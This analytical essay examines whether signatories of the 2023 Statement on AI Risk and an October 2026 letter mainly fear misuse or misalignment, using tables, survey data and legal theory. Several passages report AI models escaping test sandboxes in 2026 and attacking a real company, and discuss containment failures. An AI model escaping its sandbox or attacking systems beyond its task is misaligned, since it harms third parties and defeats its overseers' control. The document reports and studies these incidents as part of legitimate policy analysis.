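Many of the signatories have spent their careers on computer security. Dan Boneh of Stanford is a cryptographer. Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon studies how people use security and privacy tools, and Véronique Cortier of the French research agency CNRS works on electronic voting. Ron Deibert directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, which investigates spyware that governments use against journalists and activists.

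None of these four is among the first 50 names that the Center for AI Safety lists under the Statement on AI Risk. Hundreds of others signed the Statement, so this is only weak evidence that the October letter reached new people. The security researchers Hellman and Schneier had already signed the Statement in 2023.

Few signatories have publicly explained why they signed. David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told Nichols that "the current situation with AI models breaking containment during testing was a concern". He said he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in AI and security. His reason is narrow and practical, much like the letter, and he did not mention extinction or a takeover.

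A person's field doesn't reliably show why they signed. Deibert studies governments that harm people on purpose, which might suggest that he fears misuse most, but the letter he signed doesn't mention such governments. He may think misaligned systems are now the greater danger, or he may just think companies should test hacking tools more carefully.

The 2023 Statement on AI Risk named no cause for the risk, whereas everyone who signed the October letter endorsed the claim that AI models need better alignment. Unlike the 2023 signatures, the October ones therefore show broad agreement, well beyond the field of AI safety, that misalignment is a real defect in present systems. A person can believe this and still consider human extinction far-fetched.

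### The case for an ordinary security failure

Many security experts think the incidents are more a reason to improve security than to be alarmed about AI. "The current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents," Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, a September *Scientific American* article. He accepted that alignment looks much harder to work on than security, and saw that as a reason to start with security.

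Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the October letter. According to Reuters, he has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

There is good evidence of bad practice. Anthropic's testers had mistakenly left some of their tests connected to the internet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach. One researcher argued that OpenAI's agent had never been in a highly isolated environment and had just used the one connection that its operators left open. This argument is second-hand, relayed with a link to *Wired* by a user called gleem in Astronuc's physics forum thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*.

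But a weak sandbox explains only how the models could get out, not why they then attacked a real company. A model that kept to the purpose of the test would have stayed inside even a weak sandbox, or at least stopped once it got out.

Anthropic's own explanation changed in this direction. Hall reports that in July the company described its three incidents as operational failures more than alignment failures. After finding a fourth in September, it put more weight on alignment. It said the faulty tests had made the incidents possible, but the models had gone ahead because of their own biased reasoning and recklessness. This is fairly strong evidence against a purely security-based explanation, because a company that sells these models has little to gain from blaming them instead of a test set-up it can easily fix.

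The number of escapes depends on how often a model tries to get out and how often the sandbox fails to stop it. Anthropic's first review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to a news report in Astronuc's thread. Suppose, to use invented rates, that a model tried to get out in one run in 100 and the sandbox failed against one attempt in 50. There would be about 28 escapes in that many runs. A sandbox ten times as reliable would cut this to about three, and so would a model that tried a tenth as often. With both changes, the chance of at least one escape would be about 25 percent.

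The calculation uses a fixed failure rate for the sandbox, which unduly favours the view that better security is enough, because a more capable model will find holes that an earlier one missed. Center for AI Safety staff argue that strong enough containment will probably take years to build, while AI capabilities are improving much faster. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that a large, motivated group of agents working together will eventually "figure out a way". Existing defences were developed against human attackers, who need rest, unlike AI agents.

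LeCun's argument conflates whether misalignment helped cause the breach with whether the breach makes human extinction more likely. The evidence suggests that misalignment did help cause it, but one can accept this and still doubt that the breach makes extinction more likely. Schneier, for example, treated the breach as genie behaviour without predicting a takeover.

### The companies' letter in August

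On 27 August, seven weeks before the scientists' letter, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, with more than 100 supporting organisations. It warns that "AI-enabled cyber attacks" will become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and that hospitals and water treatment plants are at risk. Signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa, Mastercard, HackerOne and Trail of Bits. Hugging Face also signed, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*.

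"AI-enabled" can describe an attack by a criminal using an AI tool or an attack by the AI itself. Most of the letter fits the first meaning better. The signatories ask governments to "impose costs on attackers", which would deter a criminal gang but makes little sense for a misaligned model. They ask companies to fix old software flaws, share threat intelligence, and give under-funded hospitals and utilities access to AI that can find weaknesses. The letter does not mention the July breach, sandboxes or misalignment.

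News outlets disagreed about this letter as well. Fox Business took it as a warning about "bad actors", while a New York Times report in The Irish Times also took it as a sign of growing doubt about whether AI companies can control their models. The letter itself expresses no such doubt, so the second reading relies on the timing.

A few of the letter's requests would help against both misuse and misalignment. Better defences work against any intruder. The letter also asks AI companies to make agents traceable, which might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose models were attacking it, though only if an escaped agent still carried its label.

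The companies had an interest in describing the problem this way, because the letter draws attention to criminals and away from breaches by the companies' own models, and it recommends wider use of their products. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, accused the companies of fighting to weaken or block safeguards at the same time. None of this makes the warning false, and security firms with no AI models to defend signed it too. But the signatories are organisations, so their names don't show what any individual scientist fears.

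The two letters also give partly conflicting advice about the same models. The companies want to give many more defenders access to AI that can hack, while the scientists want it airgapped by default until better containment exists. An airgapped model can still search a copy of a hospital's software for flaws, but it can't watch the hospital's live network for intruders. A hospital that mainly fears criminals would therefore want the model connected as soon as possible, unlike one that mainly fears the model itself, which would wait for better containment.

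## How many signatories mainly fear misuse

Few signatories of the October 2026 letter, or of the hundreds who signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, have explained why they signed, but some of the best-known can be sorted by what they have said elsewhere. Of twelve prominent scientists and scholars who signed the Statement, three rank misuse as the worst danger and three rank misalignment as the worst. One treats the two as roughly equal, two fear something else most, and three have given no clear ranking.

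These numbers are uncertain because a reader could reasonably dispute half of the twelve labels. The twelve don't include heads of AI companies or Bill Gates, who signed but isn't a scientist.

### Peter Norvig's near-term list

Eleven of the twelve have come up already. The twelfth is Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the AI textbook and a former director of research at Google, where he still works as a researcher. He also teaches at Stanford.

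Norvig named misinformation, better-equipped "bad actors" and income inequality as his worries in Info-Tech Research Group's *AGI Is Here*, a podcast interview from about 2025. He didn't think AI would fundamentally change misinformation, because cheap labour already produces plenty of junk and the hard part is spreading it. He was more troubled that someone could ask a chatbot for a pathogen that would kill a billion people. Chatbots are supposed to refuse, but people can get around that with open models. He took some comfort from research by Anthropic and others suggesting that the models lacked the key information, though he could imagine a future system making a good guess from general biochemistry.

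Norvig sees this as part of a longer trend. He said that fifty years ago, imposing your will on others took something like an aircraft carrier group, and now a much cheaper set of drones can be as effective. AI makes small groups even more powerful.

Norvig also doubted that one team's AI would suddenly improve itself so fast that everyone else fell behind, but a system that improves slowly could still be misaligned. More importantly, the interviewer had asked only about risks in "the next handful of years", so his list shows what he considers urgent rather than what he considers worst. "No clear record" is the safest label for him, though he leans towards misuse.

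### Hassabis, counted apart

Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind and was its chief executive when he signed. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) describes him as its chair. He is a Nobel laureate and has thought about advanced AI for decades, but has spent 16 years building it, so he belongs with the other company heads.

In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis mostly worried about competition. He described a "prisoners' dilemma" in which a company that takes extra time to make a system safe loses ground to one that doesn't. Rivalry between the United States and China adds a second race. He would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, even if it had taken perhaps ten years longer.

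In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) explains that the body would test new models before their broad release. These tests could look for both dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour.

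Hassabis told a Dublin conference in October that the year's AI hacking incidents were "early warning shots", and that bigger ones could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up (The News International, *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'*, 2026). He called for better security and didn't compare misuse with misalignment, though some of the incidents were break-ins that nobody had asked for, which might suggest a fear of misalignment. He has no clear ranking either, although he stresses the race most.

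### Five names without a label

The Center for AI Safety's list also includes the cryptographer Martin Hellman, the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientists Dawn Song, Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang. They appear in the table as "not examined" because their interviews and writings have not yet been sorted, unlike those of the people with "no clear record".

Song and Zhang did co-write a paper on extreme AI risks, which Bengio and Hinton led and *Science* published in 2024. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes the October 2023 version as warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". At least 14 of the paper's 25 co-authors also signed the Statement. Because the paper is joint, though, it doesn't show which risk Song or Zhang mainly fears, so it isn't enough to label either of them.

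Short press interviews are seldom more helpful. Scott Niekum, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, discussed the Statement on NPR the day after its release. Michigan Public (2023) summarises his concerns as ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to longer-term catastrophe. The summary doesn't rank these concerns, so he isn't in the table.

### The table

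The last column gives the date of the latest source on each person's main fear. Some of these people have since spoken about AI without comparing the dangers.

| Signatory and field | Distance from EA | Main fear | What they call most urgent | Latest dated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer science | Outside | Misalignment first | Misuse, though the gap has narrowed | Interview with Kennedy, November 2026 |
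| Stuart Russell, computer science | Outside, but EA donors launched his centre | Misalignment first | Names disinformation as a present risk | Senate testimony, July 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer science | Outside, with some EA funding | Misalignment first | Misuse in 2023, autonomous agents in 2026 | AFP interview, September 2026 |
| Scott Aaronson, computer science | Partial: long contact with Yudkowsky's circle, later an EA grant | Misuse first | Misuse, which he expected to come first | Blog post and comments, November 2022 |
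| Daniel Dennett, philosophy | Outside | Misuse first | Counterfeit people | Essay in *The Atlantic*, May 2023 |
| Phillip Isola, computer science | No known tie | Misuse first | No separate view | Interview, spring 2023 |
| Bruce Schneier, computer security | Outside | Both | Human hackers who use AI | Essay, November 2026 |
| Martin Rees, astronomy | Outside, but co-founded a centre with Tallinn | Something else: a fragile, connected world | Biological error and terror | Podcast, after October 2024 |
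| Moshe Vardi, computer science | No known tie | Something else: jobs and their political effects | Jobs | Interview online by April 2026 |
| Andrew Barto, computer science | No known tie | No clear record | Products released without enough testing | Interviews after his 2024 Turing Award, announced in March 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz, computer science and medicine | Outside; works for Microsoft | No clear record | Mostly deliberate harms, unranked | *Guardian* report, June 2025 |
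| Peter Norvig, computer science | Outside; works for Google | No clear record | Misinformation, bad actors, inequality | Info-Tech Research Group, about 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, AI and neuroscience | Company head, counted apart | No clear record | The race, and security against AI hacks | The News International, October 2026 |
| Martin Hellman, cryptography | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | None |
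| David Chalmers, philosophy | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | None |
| Dawn Song, computer science | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Joint paper only, 2024 |
| Yi Zeng, computer science | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | None |
| Ya-Qin Zhang, computer science | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Joint paper only, 2024 |

### Three counts of support for misalignment worries

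Depending on what counts as support, all twelve of these people support worries about misalignment, or five do, or three do.

Counting every signature gives twelve out of twelve. One example of this way of counting is *Social proof of existential risks from AGI*, a LessWrong post that lists signatories of the Statement by profession. Its "Prominent Scientists" include Dennett, Rees and Aaronson, none of whom ranks misalignment first. The post's title refers to existential risk in general, which could include misuse, but even then only Aaronson fits the title well. Dennett feared mainly for freedom and civilisation, and Rees thinks human extinction is very unlikely.

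A stricter count includes only the five of the twelve who have themselves described misalignment as a serious catastrophic risk: Hinton, Russell, Bengio, Schneier and Aaronson. It leaves out Barto because he has called alignment a hard technical problem without saying that misalignment could be catastrophic.

Two of those five, Schneier and Aaronson, are debatable. The catastrophe Schneier describes falls far short of extinction, and Aaronson's 2 percent estimate for extinction also covered misuse. In the discussion under *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, one commenter called even 10 percent unreasonably low, while another comment cited Aaronson's 2 percent as one of many lower estimates. It seems reasonable to call a 2 percent risk "serious" when the risk is extinction. A reader who would exclude both men is left with Hinton, Russell and Bengio.

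Those three are also the only ones who rank misalignment first, so the strictest count is three of twelve.

More signatories meet the middle standard for misuse. At least eight of the twelve have described deliberate harm with AI as a serious catastrophic risk. They are the same five, plus Dennett, Isola and Norvig. But only a quarter of the twelve rank misuse as the worst danger.

### Dropping borderline cases and using older sources

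Some of the twelve have ties to effective altruism, so a strict reader might not count them as outsiders. Excluding Russell and Aaronson removes one person from each side, leaving two of ten who mainly fear misuse and two who mainly fear misalignment.

Ties to effective altruism are hard to judge. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who signed the Statement, says in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he heard about AI takeover online from people outside the field. Some of them may have been effective altruists, but he also studied under Bengio for years. He isn't among the twelve, but others on the list may have similar histories that nobody has asked about.

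Dropping the disputed labels makes a bigger difference. A reader could move Aaronson or Bengio to "both", Schneier or Isola to "something else", and Rees or Norvig to "misuse first". Without these six, misalignment leads by two to one among the remaining six signatories, but that is too few to support a firm conclusion.

It may be more useful to keep all twelve people and settle every doubtful case in the same direction. If they all go towards misuse, five people rank misuse first and two rank misalignment first. If they all go the other way, only Dennett ranks misuse first, and three people rank misalignment first. The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest lead for either fear.

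Using only what people had said by the end of 2023 also changes three labels, including Bengio's and Schneier's. Bengio's changes from "misalignment first" to "both", because he hadn't yet said whether accidental or deliberate loss of control was worse. Schneier's changes from "both" to "misuse first", because he hadn't yet developed the genie argument.

Hinton is the hardest to classify in 2023. *Neuron Makers* recounts his "bad actors" interview and describes his more immediate fear as a flood of fabricated text, images and video rather than killer robots. That interview fits under misuse, but he also spoke that week about surviving superior machines. "Both" is the fairest label for that year because he didn't clearly rank the dangers until December 2024.

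| People and sources counted | Signed | Call misalignment a serious catastrophic risk | Rank misalignment first | Rank misuse first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve, latest sources | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Without Russell and Aaronson | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Without the six disputed labels | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
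| All twelve, sources to the end of 2023 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

In the 2023 sources, four signatories mainly feared misuse, and only Russell clearly ranked misalignment first. If Hinton's later account of his motives is right, he belongs with Russell, making the count four to two. Either way, concern about misalignment has grown among these signatories since they signed, so relying on the latest sources would overstate how many put it first at the time.

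### What 111 anonymous experts said

A survey avoids relying on famous people. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the AI safety researchers at a Cambridge fellowship, which funded the survey.

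Participants first rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale. After reading one of four passages, chosen at random, they rated the statements again, and their opinions had barely changed.

The answers tended to form two clusters of opinions. In what Field calls the "controllable tool" view, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. A respondent could hold some opinions from each cluster.

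Field's best-known result is that 78 percent of respondents (77 percent in the results section, 78 in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up only about 9 percent of respondents, so even if all of them agreed, about 75 percent of the others must have agreed too.

But 43 percent also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20 percent agreed with both statements, assuming the same people answered both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that researchers should take a danger seriously and that the public discussion exaggerates it. Schneier thought something close to this when he signed the Statement.

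Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Of the people who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity may well make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about the subject. Knowing the term for AI systems' tendency to seek survival and control, whatever their goal, had only a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with calling the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

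Field's survey can't show how many of the Statement's signatories mainly fear misuse, because the responses are anonymous and Field chose people for their experience in AI, not for having signed anything. The nine statements in the survey also didn't mention misuse, so a person who agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe could have been thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot or of an AI that resists being switched off.

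The division between tool and agent doesn't show how many signatories mainly fear misuse, because someone who sees AI as an obedient tool may still fear the people who use it. One respondent wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". The only passage about malicious use of AI was a *Wired* article, which Field used as the baseline for comparison because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

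The survey item closest to a question about misalignment is the statement that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed. This suggests the idea is fairly common among working researchers, though those who expect such drives may not expect them to cause a catastrophe.

### Fame and the choice of questions

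The twelve signatories are in the table because they are well known and have talked about AI in public. Most of the hundreds of others who signed have probably never given an interview about it. Even in a random sample, three out of twelve would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent.

All twelve are men who work, or worked, in the United States, Canada or Britain. The full list is much more varied, with computer scientists in China and South Korea, several professors of infectious disease or epidemiology, and alignment researchers such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote the paper on the off-switch game. A signatory's field is a poor guide to what they fear, as Schneier's record shows, so it can't establish that the disease specialists fear misuse or that Hadfield-Menell fears misalignment. Guesses based on field might also cancel out in the count.

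The five people marked "not examined" could change the result on their own. If all five ranked misalignment first, its share would rise from three of twelve (25 percent) to eight of seventeen (47 percent). If none did, it would fall to three of seventeen (18 percent). The same range applies to misuse.

Interviewers also influence the record, since a signatory might give a different impression if asked different questions. In CBS News' *AI risks*, a television report from September 2026, Hinton discussed AI that teaches itself to become smarter, under a headline about whether it will "really kill us all". Norvig talked about bad actors when his interviewer asked about the next few years. At Stanford, Hassabis talked about the race between companies after his host asked whether AI labs should regulate themselves.

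It isn't clear which way reporters' questions skew the count. Reporters have had more reason to ask about AI acting on its own since the break-ins of 2026, which may explain part of the apparent shift towards misalignment. But questions about the near future are easier to answer and tend to produce answers about misuse. Nobody seems to have asked all the signatories which catastrophe they consider worst and how likely they think it is.

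## Whether counting signatures overstates agreement about misalignment

Three of the twelve signatories rank misalignment first, and five consider it a serious catastrophic risk. These figures matter little when people cite the Statement on AI Risk to show that many experts worry about AI, but they matter more when people cite it to support a policy it doesn't mention or in arguments about rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control and act against people.

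### How politicians, journalists and campaigners cite the Statement

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament that September. She presented it as a warning about "very real threats" from AI, which she didn't specify. She then asked for quick adoption of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and for a global panel of experts like the one that reports on climate science. She also offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models, so she evidently didn't read the sentence as a reason to stop building AI. She cited the signatories only as supporters of taking AI risk seriously, which is what they had signed, and made no claim about misalignment.

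News reports differ more. Roose wrote that industry leaders had warned that the technology "might one day pose an existential threat to humanity", which is close to the original statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* also described four ways Bengio thought a disaster might happen. In one, a user asks an AI for something like a plan for world domination. In the other three, an AI is given a badly specified goal, adopts harmful subgoals, or comes under something like evolutionary pressure to put its own survival first. DW credited these ideas to Bengio, so the report is accurate. But a reader who took his list as an explanation of what everyone had signed would conclude that the signatories mostly fear misalignment.

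David Krueger, the machine-learning professor who first suggested a one-sentence text, cites the Statement in arguing for action against misalignment in particular. He had suggested one sentence because he thought it would draw a broader consensus than a long letter. He has since founded Evitable, a non-profit that seeks an indefinite international moratorium on AI development. In a March 2026 commentary, *Rogue AI is already here*, he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which he thought governments could achieve by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs. He wished the world had listened in 2023, when leading experts warned that extinction risk from AI "should be a global priority". In the version Fortune published, he urged people in the next sentence to do what it takes to prevent "superintelligent rogue AI".

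Krueger's words could easily lead a reader who had never seen the Statement to think that the experts of 2023 had warned about rogue AI and asked for a shutdown, though Krueger didn't claim either.

Critics of the Statement, as well as people who want more signatures on their side, have overstated agreement about misalignment by reading it into the text. Lajoie and Sridhar's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* quotes the Statement and then objects to a focus on "a rogue superintelligence", though the Statement mentions neither rogue systems nor superintelligence.

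### What a signature can't show

Some signatories have rejected the common reading of the Statement. Schneier wrote within two days that he didn't expect extinction, and Vardi later put the chance of extinction by 2050 below 1 percent. Others gave reasons that would apply to almost any danger, including bioterrorism or an AI takeover. In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed, given that AI might draw attention away from the climate. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped that people "might actually address one of these challenges in timely fashion".

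Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which Schneier endorsed that year, on the same day the Statement came out. They thought the phrase "risks from AI" was ambiguous but implied "an autonomous rogue agent", and they asked about people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that a "rogue human" with an AI's help would be far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and would do it much sooner.

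Aaronson had argued almost the same thing six months earlier, and he signed. People who agree that bad actors are the nearer danger can therefore either sign the Statement or decline to, depending on what they think it means.

Lazar and colleagues also thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would take a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once, and the researchers should stop trying to make these systems safe and call for their elimination.

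This was a guess about several hundred people, and they offered no survey to support it. They also overlooked the possibility that a danger is years away but takes years to prepare for, which was roughly Hinton's position. Even if the guess was right, a signatory who expects a takeover in twenty years may still consider it the worst danger. The essay casts more doubt on whether the 2023 signatories thought takeover was close than on whether they feared it.

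They mainly recommended giving more weight to harms that AI was already causing, such as growing inequality. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have limited resources and should deal with the more urgent harms first. Both arguments concern what to work on, and a signatory could accept them without changing their mind about which catastrophe would be worst.

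Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, published *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter to his readers, a week after the Statement. He said he really respected Hinton and Bengio and could list risks from AI, including bias, wrong answers, lost jobs and concentrated power, but he didn't understand how AI "can lead to human extinction". He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and planned to talk to people who might be able to explain it.

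The Statement couldn't help Ng assess the case for extinction risk because it gives a conclusion without an argument. Different signatories would have given him quite different arguments. Hinton might have described a superintelligence that takes control to get its work done, while Aaronson might have described people who use AI to build a weapon. A good objection to one argument wouldn't refute the other, so Ng needed to know which signatory's argument he was assessing.

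Ng also relayed computer scientist Chris Manning's claim that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community is busy building useful software and doesn't share the views of people focused on AI safety. A list of signatures can't confirm or refute this because it doesn't show how many people read the statement and declined to sign. Most of the researchers who answered Field's survey thought their field should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is some evidence against Manning's claim, but many also thought that people overstate those risks.

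The signatures are still some evidence about misalignment. As an invented example, suppose that of 1,000 AI professors, 100 mainly fear catastrophic misuse, 100 mainly fear misalignment, and 800 don't expect a catastrophe. If half of each worried group and 5 percent of the others sign, there are 140 signatories, made up of 50 from each worried group and 40 others. About 36 percent of the signatories then mainly fear misalignment, compared with 10 percent of all the professors.

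In this example, 71 percent of signatories fear a catastrophe, compared with 20 percent of all the professors. The share who mainly fear misalignment rises from 10 percent to 36 percent, but the share who mainly fear misuse rises by the same amount, so the list doesn't help show which fear is more common. It would help only if one group were more willing to sign than the other, and nobody has measured that.

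### Why the organisers wanted a short text

The organisers can reply that they promised very little. The Center for AI Safety explains on the Statement's page that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might "open up discussion". The center also wanted to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts take "some of advanced AI's most severe risks seriously". That wording doesn't imply that the experts all take the same risks seriously.

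A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Two professors in the same department might both worry about AI but keep quiet because each expects the other to laugh. An anonymous survey could tell them that half their colleagues were worried, but neither would know about the other. If both their names are on a public list, each can see that the other is worried and knows that the other has seen the list. They can then start a conversation, even if one fears that someone will use AI to create a plague and the other fears the AI itself.

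More practically, Hendrycks told Meyer that the Statement was short because a longer text can lose its core message and "people might object to small details". People would certainly have objected to a named cause of extinction too, though that is more than a small detail. Hendrycks hoped the Statement would lead others to think about which policies could reduce the risks.

Hendrycks was also open about the range of causes he had in mind. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* quotes an email in which he told CBS that there were "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", including bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's press release was less careful. It credited the coalition with showing that extinction risk from "advanced, future AI systems" is among the most important problems in the world. Signatures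 can show that these people take a risk seriously, but not how large the risk is, and the release's wording makes the AI systems sound like the source of the danger.

The organisers' reasons are a good defence of the text, but not of later citing the signatures as support for a narrower claim, because the center got so many signatures partly by leaving that claim out.

Another reply is that people who stress misuse often fear loss of control too. Hinton and Bengio both fear it, though they considered misuse more urgent in 2023, and so does Marcus, who signed the pause letter. This is less true of the people who rank misuse as the worst danger. Of the three in the count, only Aaronson has described misalignment as a serious catastrophic risk.

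The best reply is that later statements mention control or alignment. The Superintelligence Statement makes control a condition for lifting its prohibition, and the signatories of the October 2026 letter on hacking explicitly endorsed better alignment. Anyone who wants to cite signatures as evidence of concern about misalignment can use these texts instead. But they show what people meant in 2023 only if the same people signed, and even then those people may have changed their minds. Hinton, Russell and Bengio signed the 2023 statement and both later texts, but their views were already well known.

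### Agreeing without sharing a reason

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argued that well-functioning legal systems often rely on people who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. For example, three judges can rule that a city must allow a protest march without settling why speech deserves protection. One may think free speech helps people find the truth, another may think it's a basic right, and the third may just note that the city allowed a similar march last year.

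Sunstein's original idea fits the Statement on AI Risk poorly. He describes people who disagree about an abstraction and move to something more particular, but the Statement's signatories agreed on a very general sentence and left out the particulars.

Sunstein's later version of the idea fits better. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) also covers agreements on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech". He considered such agreements crucial to making constitutions, because people can vote for a phrase while disagreeing about what it will require. But a country with a constitution usually has courts that settle those disagreements case by case. Nobody has the job of deciding what "a global priority" requires, so von der Leyen could quote it in support of the AI Act and Krueger could quote it in support of a shutdown.

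Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy two years before the Statement. They hoped that people worried about AI's near-term effects and people worried about its long-term effects could back the same policies without resolving their differences. That division differs from the one between misuse and misalignment, but much of the reasoning carries over. One of their examples is a norm of caution about publishing AI research that others could misuse. Some people would support it because they fear criminals or misinformation, and others because they fear the open development of very advanced systems.

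They took encouragement from the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists maintained strong agreement on concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 arms control treaty.

Stix and Maas also warned about agreements that stop at a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible. They called this "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people lose the chance to argue openly about their differences and don't get a policy in return. The Statement contains no policy, but it doesn't seem to have stopped anyone from arguing. Schneier, Aaronson, Hinton and Bengio have all since written or spoken at length about what they fear.

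The other two open letters fit Sunstein's original idea better because both ask for something specific. The pause letter asked for a six-month halt, and people signed it over concerns ranging from lost jobs to extinction. The agreement was still odd, since almost none of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec contacted had much hope of getting the pause. The October 2026 letter is the clearest example, because people who fear criminals and people who fear the models themselves can both want the containment it asks for.

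An agreement reached without discussing reasons may not last. Stix and Maas pointed out that the people involved can't tell in advance where it will break down. If containment becomes reliable, for instance, a signatory who mainly wanted to stop accidental break-ins may see no reason for further limits, while one who fears a much more capable system may want them even more.

When people can agree on a measure only by leaving out their reasons, it's fair to cite all of them in support of the measure, but not in support of any one reason.

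### Four measures and the signatories they can claim

Campaigners for a new law often say that famous scientists support it. Whether this is fair depends on the law and on what each scientist fears. The category "misuse" is too broad to settle the question, because someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears their own government may want opposite things from a law.

| Measure | For someone who fears criminals and terrorists | For someone who fears powerful governments and companies | For someone who fears misaligned systems |
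|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on releasing model weights | Strong reason to support it | Reason to hesitate, because it leaves the best models in fewer hands | Some reason, because fewer groups could run an unsafe agent |
| Screening of DNA orders | Strong reason if they fear engineered disease | Little reason, because a state can make its own DNA | Some reason, because an AI would need to get DNA made too |
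| Alignment research | Depends on whether models learn to refuse harmful requests | Little reason, because an aligned system may serve its owner better | Strong reason |
| A halt to superintelligence | Limited reason, because it leaves present models in use | Some reason, because nobody could use it to dominate others | Strong reason |

Hinton and Bengio both support limits on open weights. Although they rank misalignment first, their reasons here are largely about what people might do. Hinton fears that anyone could retrain a released model for harmful purposes, and Bengio fears that someone might deliberately set an agent loose. Campaigners can cite both in support of limits, but others who fear misuse may disagree. Schneier, who worries most about human hackers, considers export controls futile because anyone can already download a capable open model. Lazar and colleagues feared that the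 rules company leaders had proposed for future rogue AI would "further cement their power", and a signatory who fears concentrated power could object to limits on weights for the same reason.

Screening DNA orders is probably the easiest of the four measures to support, since it blocks a dangerous order whether a terrorist or an AI is behind it. Horvitz helped improve the screening software, so it is fair to cite him in support even though he has no clear ranking of the dangers. Rees's fear of engineered disease gives him a reason to support screening too, but that doesn't mean he has endorsed it. Screening would do nothing about Dennett's counterfeit people or the AI weapons that Isola expects countries to build. Its supporters could leave misalignment out of their case without weakening it.

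Campaigners for alignment research can fairly cite Hinton, Russell, Bengio and the scientists who signed the October 2026 letter. They can also cite Aaronson, who has worked on alignment despite ranking misuse first. They have weaker grounds for citing the other signatories who mainly fear misuse, because anyone who shares Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's worry about obedient models might want funding only for research that also teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

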